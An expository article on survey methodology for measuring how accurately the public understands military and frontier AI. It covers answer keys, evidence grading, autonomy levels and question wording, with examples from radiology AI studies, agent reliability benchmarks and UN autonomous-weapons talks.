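# Measuring the accuracy of public beliefs about current military and frontier AI

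## What it means to be right or wrong about AI

Public beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are ordinary people's beliefs about what AI systems can do, how reliably they do it, who uses them and how far they act without a person's approval. Some of these beliefs are wrong, which matters politically because people judge proposals to regulate AI partly by what they think AI already does. There are many opinion polls on AI, but most record what people hope, fear or favour, so they cannot show whether people's beliefs are accurate.

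Most of the proposals concern military AI and frontier AI. Military AI is AI that armed forces develop or use, from logistics and image analysis to weapons. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the agents that companies build on them, which are software that can take actions, such as browsing the web or running code, as well as produce text. The two subjects were fairly easy to separate until 2026, when general-purpose models became central to public disputes over military use, including one between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The public may not distinguish between them. Most people have no direct experience of military technology, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that they rely instead on what they know of AI from daily life.

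### Beliefs and attitudes

"AI weapons have attacked people without human approval" expresses a factual belief. It is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about it, and evidence could in principle settle it. "Such weapons will be common in ten years" is a forecast. It will turn out to be right or wrong, but nobody can score it on the day of the interview. "It is wrong to let a machine decide to kill" is a value judgement, and "my country should sign a treaty against these weapons" is a policy preference. Both are attitudes, which express approval or disapproval. Evidence cannot show attitudes to be mistaken, though they may rest on mistaken factual beliefs.

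Ordinary surveys mix forecasts with value judgements. Jungherr and colleagues used a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries. Respondents judged whether AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment (a forecast), whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable (a value judgement), and how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. One of the six was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. People rated it on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate", and it ranked last in every country.

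A factual question on the same subject would be "Has any country's military used a system of this kind in combat? Yes, no, or don't know." Two people may both have answered "not at all appropriate" in the poll, even though one thinks armies use such systems every week and the other thinks they exist only in films. Two others may both know exactly how such systems are used in combat and still give opposite ratings because one of them is a pacifist. The low rating is therefore good evidence of what the public will accept, but it can't be used to measure public knowledge.

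The two kinds of question also require different handling of missing answers. Some respondents in the nine-country survey chose "cannot assess", and Jungherr and colleagues used a statistical procedure to fill in the missing ratings. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain support. Filling in answers to a factual question would remove one of the main findings, the number of people who do not know.

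Facts and values are not always this easy to separate. A phrase like "killer robot" both describes a weapon and judges it, so a respondent who rejects the phrase may still accept the fact. Some factual claims also have no public answer yet, because the evidence is secret or disputed. An answer key, the dated list of statements researchers use to score beliefs, therefore needs an "unsettled" category as well as true and false.

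### Capability, reliability and use

People often confuse factual claims about AI's capability, reliability, and use. Capability means that a system can do a task, usually as shown in a test. Reliability means that it does the task consistently, even when conditions vary a little, and without rare disastrous failures. Use means that people employ it for the task outside the laboratory.

The gap between capability and reliability can be measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one covering general assistant work such as web research and the other simulating an airline's customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, the consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five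 successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures how consistent the results are, not how good they are.

Consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed on the next attempt. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved unevenly. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. But accuracy and reliability are distinct whatever the size of the gap between them. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If its failures are independent, it completes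 ten tasks in a row without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

An AI system's use does not follow from its reliability, nor its reliability from its use. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the assistants were still unreliable, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. New York City deployed a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. It is therefore unsafe to infer from a system's wide use that it works well, or from its mistakes that nobody would use it.

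Diplomats have also had to distinguish capability from reliability. States have been negotiating over autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The July 2026 draft of the group's report characterized the weapons in one paragraph and set requirements of predictability and reliability in another. The International Committee of the Red Cross defended this arrangement in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A weapon could fit the description and still fail the requirements, so a survey needs separate items for "autonomous weapons exist" and "autonomous weapons hit what they should."

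### Autonomy

How much an AI system can do is separate from how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision. In the paper's example, the same model with the same tools is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at five levels of autonomy. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At the third, the agent runs the project and consults the user on direction. At the fourth, the user is only an approver, and at the fifth, only an observer. Even a program that can only do arithmetic is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

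An AI agent's capability limits how much people can sensibly delegate to it, but does not determine how much they actually delegate. For this reason, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses one scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for the autonomy its owners allow it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scheme that separates the two less sharply, with autonomy rising as capability grows, and notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

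For questions to the public, three steps are enough.

| Step | Division of labour | Military example | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | AI analyses or recommends; a person decides | Software picks out possible targets for an air strike | An agent suggests search terms to a researcher |
| Human in the loop | The system acts, but only after a person approves | A drone tracks a vehicle and fires when its operator confirms | An agent fills a shopping basket and pays when the user agrees |
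| Full autonomy | Once activated, the system acts without further human action | A defence system detects and destroys enemy units | An agent processes calculations unsupervised |

Even specialists find it hard to put these steps into plain questions. The six uses in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues combine the three steps with lethal and non-lethal purposes. The item for lethal use with a human in the loop describes AI systems that suggest options for attack during combat. It doesn't mention anyone approving anything, so by the table's definitions it describes decision support. Respondents could not have told from the wording which step the researchers meant. This does little harm to a study of attitudes, where the broad ordering of the uses matters, but in a knowledge test a right answer could be marked wrong.

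Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee control. Jungherr and colleagues note that scholars consider human control "meaningful" only if the person understands what the system is doing, can step in, and answers for the result. An officer who approves targets faster than anyone could check them still counts as a human in the loop. A survey can ask whether a person approved a strike, which is a factual question, but whether the approval was meaningful is partly a judgement.

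Fully autonomous weapons still involve people. The definition in United States policy, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) quotes it, covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A person still switches the weapon on and may also have told it what to look for. Shortly before the expert group adopted its report in September 2026, its chair explained, in a United Nations transcript of the session, that a weapon still fits the characterization when people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. A respondent who thinks an autonomous weapon must start fights on its own initiative may deny that such weapons exist only because they are using a different definition.

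Both definitions depend on what a weapon is able to do. The chair stressed that the words "is capable of" determine what the group's text covers, and that neither a weapon's design purpose nor its primary function matters. That choice may suit a treaty, but it makes factual reporting easy to misread. An Agence France-Presse story in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that countries are already "using weapons capable of selecting targets" and attacking them without human intervention. The sentence can be true even if every crew so far has kept the weapon in a mode where a person approves each shot. Many readers will take it to mean that machines have already attacked people on their own, which is a stronger claim that needs separate evidence.

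### Exaggeration and underestimation

A belief exaggerates AI if it overstates what the record shows AI can do or does by itself, and underestimates AI if it understates either. Both terms apply to a belief about a particular ability at a particular date. Labelling a whole person an exaggerator is usually a mistake, because the same person can make both errors. For example, someone may assume that a coding agent which solved a problem yesterday will solve it today, and also that hardly any programmers use such tools. This person exaggerates reliability and underestimates use. Likewise, someone may believe that AI targeting never picks the wrong building, yet not know that armed forces use AI to find targets at all. If a researcher scores exaggerations as positive and underestimates as negative, then adds them up, the errors cancel and a badly mistaken person appears well calibrated.

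Political scientists have seen this pattern in other fields. *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey in which Illinois residents greatly overestimated the share of the national budget that went to welfare, which was about 1%. They also underestimated the share of recipients who had been on welfare for more than eight years.

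People can overestimate a quantity without having held any belief about it before they were asked. A Duke University dissertation, *Misinformed?*, drew on estimates of the size of 42 demographic groups by 35,000 people in 22 countries. When people are uncertain, they overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones because they hedge towards the middle. The Illinois budget question, whose true answer is 1%, invites this error. So would a question about the percentage of air strikes in which a weapon chose its own target, if the true figure is close to zero. A high average answer might show only that people had no idea, even though it would look as if science fiction had shaped their beliefs.

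### The uninformed and the misinformed

Kuklinski and colleagues made it standard in research on political knowledge to distinguish between informed, uninformed and misinformed people. Informed people hold an accurate factual belief. Uninformed people hold no belief on the matter, or can only guess. Misinformed people confidently hold a wrong belief. A plain quiz cannot separate the uninformed from the misinformed, because people who do not know will often pick an answer anyway.

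The Illinois study separated misinformed people from uninformed ones by measuring confidence. Interviewers asked a random group of about 300 people six multiple-choice questions about welfare and, after each answer, how sure they were. Between two-thirds and 90% got each question wrong, and only 3% of people got more than half right. On every question, a majority felt very or fairly confident in their answer. On most questions, the people furthest from the truth were the most confident. Among those who correctly said that 7% of families were on welfare, 47% were confident, compared with 74% of those who said 25%.

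The difference between being uninformed and being misinformed matters for policy for two reasons. First, a shared false belief can reverse a majority that uninformed voters would only have narrowed. Suppose 1,000 voters are deciding on a proposed rule on AI, and the 400 who know the facts split 240 to 160 in favour. If the other 600 are merely uninformed and split evenly, the rule wins by 540 to 460. If those 600 instead share a false belief that inclines them against the rule, and split 240 to 360, it loses by 480 to 520. Second, the two may need different remedies. A person with no answer may accept one when it is offered, but a person who is sure of a wrong answer has to give that up first. When interviewers told another group in Illinois the correct figures, its views on welfare policy did not differ from those of people who had not been told. In a small follow-up with students, a single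 correct figure did have an effect when it came straight after their own wrong estimate.

Later work casts doubt on how many people are misinformed in the strong sense. *Misinformed?* estimates that misperceptions reported in surveys are four times more likely to be uncertain guesses than firm beliefs. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) put the same questions to the same people twice, in five surveys on subjects from government budgets to COVID-19. Respondents who had claimed 100% certainty about a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had claimed the same certainty about a wrong answer gave it about 0.75. The pattern was similar for falsehoods that no politician has promoted, such as the idea that lasers work by focusing sound waves. Graham concludes that most confident errors are "miseducated" guesses, which people work out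 on the spot from half-relevant things they remember.

This weakens the argument about remedies more than the argument about majorities. If few people are deeply attached to their errors about AI, correcting them may be easier than the Illinois results suggest. But miseducated guesses can still shift a majority, because people who have seen the same films and headlines will draw on the same half-relevant memories and may well guess in the same direction.

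Researchers can also mistake informed people for misinformed ones if the answer key is wrong. In one of the benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of the 50 airline tasks turned out to contain errors, including wrong official answers. On the full set, agents that had solved a task and reported high confidence looked overconfident because the key marked them wrong. A survey respondent who knows more about AI than the person who wrote the answer key would be marked wrong in the same way.

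## Building an answer key

In July 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and the polling firm Echelon Insights gave 1,547 American adults a quiz of 20 true-or-false items about AI. Only 16% passed, according to GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI*. One item asked whether AI can analyse chest X-rays at least as accurately as a radiologist. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had contributed to work on a system for this task, leaned towards "don't know", according to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from his education company DeepLearning.AI. The system had performed about as well as people, which suggested "true", but systems that beat people in a research laboratory often do worse outside it.

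A quiz that gives credit only for "true" or "false" would give Ng no point, but the item is at fault. Researchers can prevent most such faults by building the key in a fixed order. They word the claim so that evidence could settle it, name the system and the conditions, grade the evidence, and date the answer. Then they ask independent experts to record the correct answer, and they drop any item the experts dispute or mark it as unsettled.

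### Wording the claim

A claim belongs in an answer key only if researchers can say in advance what evidence would show it to be true or false. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a study of tests for people training for jobs that involve AI, includes an item that asks which of several statements about generative AI is false. The official answer, "It has a deep understanding of the content it generates", does not meet this standard. Some readers will take "understanding" to mean answering new questions about a text correctly, which models often do. Others will take it to mean a conscious grasp of meaning, for which there is no agreed test. Two people could therefore accept every published result about a model's behaviour and still disagree about the item. Some surveys count "guessing the next word" as a correct description of a chatbot, which raises a similar problem.

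The usual fix is to replace the disputed word with something an observer could check. A claim about understanding could become "Chatbots can answer questions about a document they have not seen before", which a few trials would settle. "AI decides who dies in war" could become "An armed force has used software that recommends people as targets", which documents or testimony could confirm. The new wording also makes clear that the item concerns decision support, not an autonomous weapon.

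### Naming the system and the conditions

The X-ray item had a different defect, because it didn't specify which AI, which radiologist or which standard of accuracy it meant. Evidence could settle it only after someone decides these.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, compared five AI systems with the radiologists of a hospital in Seoul. Each system wrote reports on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients from the images alone. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the ones in the hospital's files without knowing the source of any of them. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their ratings of the human reports, compared with 5.3% for a system called AIRead and 16.8% to 43.0% for the other four. By this measure, the claim that "AI is better than radiologists"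 was true only of AIRead.

The answer also depends on the threshold. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which seven radiologists judged AI reports on X-rays from several care settings. They accepted 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the human ones when they allowed minor revisions, but 66.8% and 75.7% when they allowed none. The AI also caught more of the abnormalities that needed follow-up (81.2% against 59.4%), but it correctly cleared fewer of the patients who had none (81.0% against 93.6%). None of these figures alone measures "accuracy", so an item that uses the word must define it.

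The answer key also needs to specify versions, because "Microsoft's X-ray model" could refer to either MAIRA-2 or the later MAIRA-X. MAIRA-2 was one of the four weaker systems in Seoul, with unacceptable misses in 24.5% of ratings. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, a study of MAIRA-X, nine radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of AI reports and 3.0% of the originals. The two studies define errors differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

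The human benchmark also varies. Wu, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Chest Radiograph Interpretations by Artificial Intelligence Algorithm vs Radiology Residents*, compared an algorithm with trainees, so a rough match does not show that it performs as well as a specialist. Specialists' performance can also vary with their circumstances. In Seoul, the fully qualified radiologists had slightly more unacceptable misses (15.8%) than the trainees (13.3%). Lim and colleagues point out that a strike by junior doctors had left the senior ones covering the emergency department on top of their normal work.

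A better item would read: "In at least one published study, specialists rated an AI system's chest X-ray reports above those of hospital radiologists." This claim is true but narrower than the original, and a respondent who gets it right may still have a poor idea of how AI performs in most hospitals. Researchers who want to measure knowledge of both the published result and typical performance need two items.

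### Grading the evidence

The correct answer can come from official documents, published tests, incident reports or the majority view of experts. Each source is reliable for only some claims.

Official documents settle what a government or company has decided, permitted or said, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of AI tools for radiology proves the claim "regulators have approved such tools", but not that the tools are accurate in ordinary use. Louis Plesner, who led a Danish study of four commercial products, said in *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, a release from the Radiological Society of North America, that accuracy in ordinary use was still unclear. Similarly, military directives can establish that a defence ministry requires a person to approve each strike, but not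 that crews always wait for that approval.

Published tests are the best evidence of capability if they measure what their names suggest. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer questions about an X-ray without using it, so a good score may not mean that a model can read X-rays. A test's answers may also be poor. *Cross-modal triage network* (Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta, 2026) describes a system that sorts X-rays by urgency. The system's agreement with labels that software had extracted from written reports was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its agreement with radiologists was lower. Ghulam and colleagues concluded that high scores against software-extracted labels are not enough to justify clinical use.

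A good test result may also change little in practice. In a trial at five NHS hospitals in Britain, AI moved abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Patients with lung cancer still waited about as long for a diagnosis, with medians of 44 and 46 days in the two groups. The trial's leader said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the delays came later, while patients waited for scans, clinic slots and meetings. The answer key therefore needs separate entries, with different answers, for "Hospitals have used AI to prioritise X-rays" and "AI prioritisation speeds up cancer diagnosis".

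Incident reports are good evidence that something has happened at least once, but weak evidence of how often it happens, because nobody counts the uneventful uses and the people responsible may prefer to keep quiet. The wording can also leave it unclear whether a weapon attacked on its own or was only capable of doing so, as in a United Nations report on drones in Libya.

Expert majorities are easy to collect, but a vote on what AI should do can't serve as the correct answer to a question about what it can do. At its 2025 meeting, the same radiological society held a debate on whether AI should read chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. In an informal poll, 68.4% sided with the speaker who said it was not ready, and 31.6% sided with his opponent. But RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* shows that the speakers disagreed about more than accuracy, because the opponent argued that reading these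 images no longer requires a medical degree. The vote is a fair record of what some specialists think should happen.

Forecasts are even worse. *Should I have become a radiologist?*, by Kawthalkar, quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. In the Danish study, published in 2023 and described by Health Imaging, 72 radiologists still did better than the four commercial tools on 2,040 X-rays. Experts can also underestimate progress. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and wrote a month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, that those on software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

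For the same reason, expert opinion about AI's effects is not a fact to score the public against. An answer key can include the statement "most AI researchers expect AI to improve working life" if a sound survey of those researchers exists, but that item tests only whether people know what researchers think.

Four grades are enough to turn these cautions into a rule.

| Grade | Evidence | What the key may do with it | Example |
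|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several independent tests or investigations that agree, or a document that is itself the fact | Key the claim true or false | A regulator's approval of a product |
| B | One independent test or investigation with a published method | Key it true or false, with the conditions in the wording | The Danish comparison of four tools |
| C | A developer, seller or armed force reporting on its own system | Key it only with attribution, as in "the company reports" | Microsoft's figures for MAIRA-X |
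| D | Unnamed sources, demonstrations, forecasts | Mark it unsettled | Hinton's five-year forecast |

Some evidence falls between grades. The Seoul study lists Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead, among its author affiliations. The blind ratings protect against bias, but a careful researcher would give the result for AIRead a C until another team repeats it, and the results for the other four systems a B. Self-interest matters less when outsiders can check a result themselves, so a mathematical proof that a computer has verified gets an A no matter who announces it.

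### Dating the answer and asking independent experts

Each AI item should have a date in the answer key and, where the answer may soon change, in the question as well. The key should also record when somebody last checked the entry. For example, in spring 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) asked 5,101 American adults who was running Tesla and Twitter in April 2023. Twitter had become X by the time the results came out in August, but the answer, Elon Musk, was still correct because the item specified the month, and the report explained the name change.

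Next, the researcher gives the items to several experts who did not help write them. Each expert works alone, without seeing the intended answers. They mark each item true, false or unsettled, cite the evidence, and note any ambiguous wording. The group should include people who do not work for the companies or armed forces concerned. Few people know both military systems and frontier models well, so most surveys that cover both will need two panels.

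Several keyers are better than one only if each is fairly reliable and they do not all make the same mistake. Suppose three experts each have a 90% chance of keying a true-or-false item correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%. If each has only a 70% chance, the majority is right about 78% of the time. Unreliable keyers are a practical worry in radiology. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, the 2018 study to which Ng was probably referring, took the majority vote of three specialists as the truth for its 420 test images. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites an earlier study in which radiologists misread as many as 30% of radiographs. Errors are also rarely independent. Three experts who have read the same mistaken news story will all give the same wrong answer, so each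 must name the evidence as well as the answer.

When experts disagree, the researcher has to find out why. If they read the claim differently, the wording is at fault, and the researcher should reword or drop the item. If they read it the same way but weigh the evidence differently, the item can stay in the key as unsettled. A majority vote would hide this distinction. With five experts, a reasonable rule is to key an item true or false only when at least four agree and any dissenter, after seeing their evidence, has no specific objection.

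### Secrecy

An answer key can cover only the public record, because armed forces classify much of what their systems do and AI laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. Independent testing covers only part of the rest. METR, for example, has published results for only some frontier models.

One well-documented case is enough to show that an armed force has used a certain kind of weapon, but a lack of public reports cannot show that none ever has. It therefore doesn't justify keying "no country has used such a weapon" as true. A safer wording is "no government has publicly confirmed using such a weapon", which researchers can settle by searching government statements.

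With the safer wording, some respondents will answer "false" because they suspect secret use, and they may be right about the use even though they are wrong about the item. The word "publicly" reduces this problem, but hurried respondents will miss it. A follow-up question asking whether respondents think such a weapon has been used in secret would separate suspicion from ignorance. Researchers should report the answers to that question but not score them.

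The gaps in the record are also systematic. An armed force may exaggerate a weapon's abilities to deter enemies or attract buyers, or hide a weapon to avoid blame. Companies publicise successes more readily than failures. The public record therefore probably understates the most advanced capabilities and may well overstate reliability. This means respondents marked wrong for overestimating what AI can do are more likely to actually be right than those marked wrong for overestimating AI's reliability.

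### How a key expires: the 2021 quiz

The Allen Institute's quiz is now mainly of historical interest, but its results show how quickly an answer key can go out of date. Large majorities of respondents knew that AI learns from large quantities of data, that smart speakers use AI, and that banks use it to detect fraud. About half knew that an AI system could beat the best chess players. On other items, most respondents did not give the key's answer. The quiz marked 79% wrong for believing that AI could write basic software programs by itself, and 64% wrong for believing that it could transcribe conversations as well as an adult. Another 43% said that AI could understand cause and effect, which the key also marked as false, and 32% did not know. Sources differ slightly on the pass mark. GeekWire gives it as better than 60%, while *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* says that 12 correct answers out of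 20, or exactly 60%, were enough.

Here are three of the items with answers for December 2026.

| Item | 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write basic software programs by itself | Keyed false | True |
| AI can analyse chest X-rays at least as accurately as a radiologist | Disputed by specialists | Unsettled as worded; true of some systems on some measures |
| AI can understand cause and effect | Keyed false | Drop, or replace with a task that people can observe |

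The correct answer to the software item has reversed. METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long a human expert needs for each one. It then fits a curve relating task length to an agent's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. In early 2026 the figure for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was about five hours. A basic program takes an expert far less time than that. Anyone who gave people the old quiz today and scored it with the original answers would report a correct belief as an exaggeration.

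Re-keying that one item would noticeably change the average score. If people answered as they did in 2021, 79% would gain a point and at most 21% would lose one, so the average would rise by at least 0.58 points out of 20. The people who answered "true" in 2021 were still wrong, because the item asked about AI at that time. Comparing the 16% who passed then with the result of a later survey is valid only if each survey's key was correct when people took it.

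The X-ray item is now closer to "true" than it was. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, includes one large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Given that study and the results from Seoul, an unqualified "false" is indefensible, but an unqualified "true" would still be wrong for most of the systems that Lim and colleagues tested.

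The cause-and-effect item has no proper answer because, like the item on "deep understanding", it depends on what a person means by its terms. A replacement might ask whether AI systems can find the fault that makes a computer program crash. That task requires tracing a cause, and anyone can watch AI systems do it.

The tests behind an answer key also go out of date. METR enlarged its set of tasks at the start of 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models were close to solving all of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Researchers can still use these tests to show that AI writes basic programs, but they should not build an item around the exact limit of the strongest models, which the tests can no longer measure precisely.

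Once someone has shown that AI can do a task under stated conditions, that entry usually stays true, but an entry saying that AI cannot do a task can become false on any day. A researcher should check every entry of the second kind just before the survey begins. Old keys tend to make the public look more prone to exaggerating AI than it is, and they miss people whose beliefs are out of date. Nicole DeCario and Oren Etzioni, who wrote up the 2021 quiz for the Allen Institute, asked who would set a standard for AI literacy and who would update it as the field changed. A research team can answer the second question for its own survey by naming the person responsible for each entry.

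### Judging someone else's key

A reader who meets a headline about how little the public knows about AI can check the key behind it with a few questions.

- Did the researchers publish every item with its official answer?
- Could evidence settle each claim, or does the answer depend on a word such as "think" or "understand"?
- Does each item say which system it means, under what conditions, and compared with whom?
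- What is the evidence for each answer, and did it come from the developer or user of the system?
- On what date did someone last check the answers, especially the ones that say AI cannot do something?
- Did experts who had not written the items key them separately, and what happened to the items they disputed?
- Do any answers rest on the absence of public evidence about classified or unreleased systems?
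- Does the key treat a forecast, or the majority opinion of experts, as a fact?

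## Writing and scoring the questions

Once researchers have an answer key showing which claims about AI are true, they still have to turn each entry into a question and the answers into a score. Either step can make the same public look well informed or badly mistaken. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, that questions about knowledge often ask respondents to rate their own understanding. Such ratings measure how informed people feel, so researchers who want to know whether people are right need questions with right and wrong answers.

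### Question formats

True-or-false items are quick to answer, so a survey can include many of them, but a person who knows nothing will get about half of them right. Multiple choice makes guessing less likely to succeed if the wrong options are about as tempting as the right one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and paid for correct answers. One question asked whether large language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction techniques (the official answer), by a predefined set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, less than the third expected from random guessing. The wrong options evidently attracted people, so it is also worth reporting how many chose each one.

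Some surveys ask whether AI can already do something, will be able to one day, or never will. The middle option suits people who expect a breakthrough but don't think it has happened yet. On a true-or-false question, they might answer "true" to show that they take AI seriously. Researchers can score only whether someone chose "already", because choosing between "one day" and "never" is a forecast.

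The extra answer options may change the result a good deal. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares three polls in which 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents said that AI was already smarter than humans. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024), the polls with the two lower figures let people say that AI might become smarter eventually. The poll with 22% asked only which was smarter. The polls also had different samples, so the options may not explain the whole difference.

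For most capability items, a better format shows two opposite statements and asks which is closer to the truth: "AI systems can find the fault that makes a computer program crash" or "AI systems cannot do this." *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a study of people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, favors this format over asking whether a single statement is true. Respondents can't simply agree when they have to choose between two statements. The statements should appear in random order.

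About half the items should also describe things AI cannot do. If eight of ten describe things it can do, someone who believes every claim about AI scores 80%. False items are harder to write, because those sure to stay false are often absurd, such as a claim that AI can predict lottery numbers, and plausible ones may come true before the survey ends. Claims that overstate AI's reliability tend to stay false longer, for example "an AI agent that completes a task once will complete it every time."

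### "Not sure" and looking things up

Polls rarely offer "don't know" as an answer. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered "don't know" or "not sure". In the paper's own experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, some respondents answered questions about politics in the usual commercial style. Others had a "don't know" option and an introduction that told them it was fine not to know. With these changes, the share of correct answers was 6 to 8 percentage points lower. Respondents' advantage on questions whose answers suited their party also fell, from 35 points to about 21. Because the experiment changed several features together, it cannot show how much effect the "don't know" option had by itself.

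Critics of offering a "don't know" option say that cautious people choose it even when they would have answered correctly. If some groups are more cautious than others, differences in their scores partly reflect caution rather than knowledge. Shen and colleagues cite several studies which found that "don't know" answers hide very little knowledge. Graham thinks the option filters out blind guesses, but that the people who do answer may still not firmly believe what they say.

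A test of beliefs about AI should offer "not sure" as an answer, because one of its aims is to measure how many people are uninformed. Researchers who worry that this option hides what some people know can ask those who choose it for their best guess and report these guesses separately. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, some of these people knew more than they admitted.

The headline accuracy figure also depends on how researchers count "not sure" answers. If 40% of respondents are right, 20% are wrong and 40% are not sure, accuracy is 40% among all respondents but 67% among those who gave an answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports percentages of all respondents and puts refusals in the same column as "not sure". For a knowledge test, reporting refusals separately is better because a person who refuses may well know the answer.

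Online respondents can search the web for answers or ask a chatbot. Before the questions, Shen and colleagues asked people to commit to not looking up answers or asking anyone, which adds no expense to a survey. Researchers can also record how long each answer takes, or add a catch question that hardly anyone would know offhand, such as the number of pages in a particular regulation. Most people who get it right will have looked it up, and researchers can check whether the results change when those people are excluded. Paying for correct answers makes people take more care, but it also gives them a reason to search.

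### Wording and framing

People answering a question about "AI" may have different things in mind. secondraven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and opinion was almost evenly split. Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. secondraven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that they had been judging different kinds of AI. These questions were about attitudes, but a factual question that says only "AI" can be misunderstood in the same way. Swapping one broad label for another may matter less. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey that asked which applications use "AI", "robots" or both, and found little difference between the terms.

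The answer options in a poll can influence the estimates people give. AI Impacts found two polls on the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct within about a century. The median estimate was 1% in one and 15% in the other. The first poll offered six options, and 1% was the third-lowest. People with no estimate of their own may assume that the middle of a list is a reasonable answer. The same could happen with a factual question, such as what share of programmers use AI, so letting people type a number is safer.

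A question's wording can also trigger loyalties unrelated to the fact being tested. In a 2012 YouGov survey that Shen and colleagues analysed, a question about unemployment since the 2010 elections mentioned either that Republicans had regained control of Congress or that Democrats had kept the Senate. Changing which party was mentioned changed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' accuracy by about 16 points. An item about AI that needlessly names an unpopular company or a current war may have a similar effect. But some wordings that look biased do little harm. When Shen and colleagues removed the phrase "some people believe" before false claims, the gap did not shrink.

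A difference between two polls can only suggest that wording matters, because the samples and dates differ too. To measure the effect, researchers have to give different wordings to random halves of one sample.

### Who answers

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a standing US panel whose recruiters draw households at random from a list that covers about 97% of the household population, then contact them by post, email and telephone, and in person. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed themselves up, usually for small payments. Of the AI surveys for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used online samples with quotas or other adjustments, and 43% used online samples without them.

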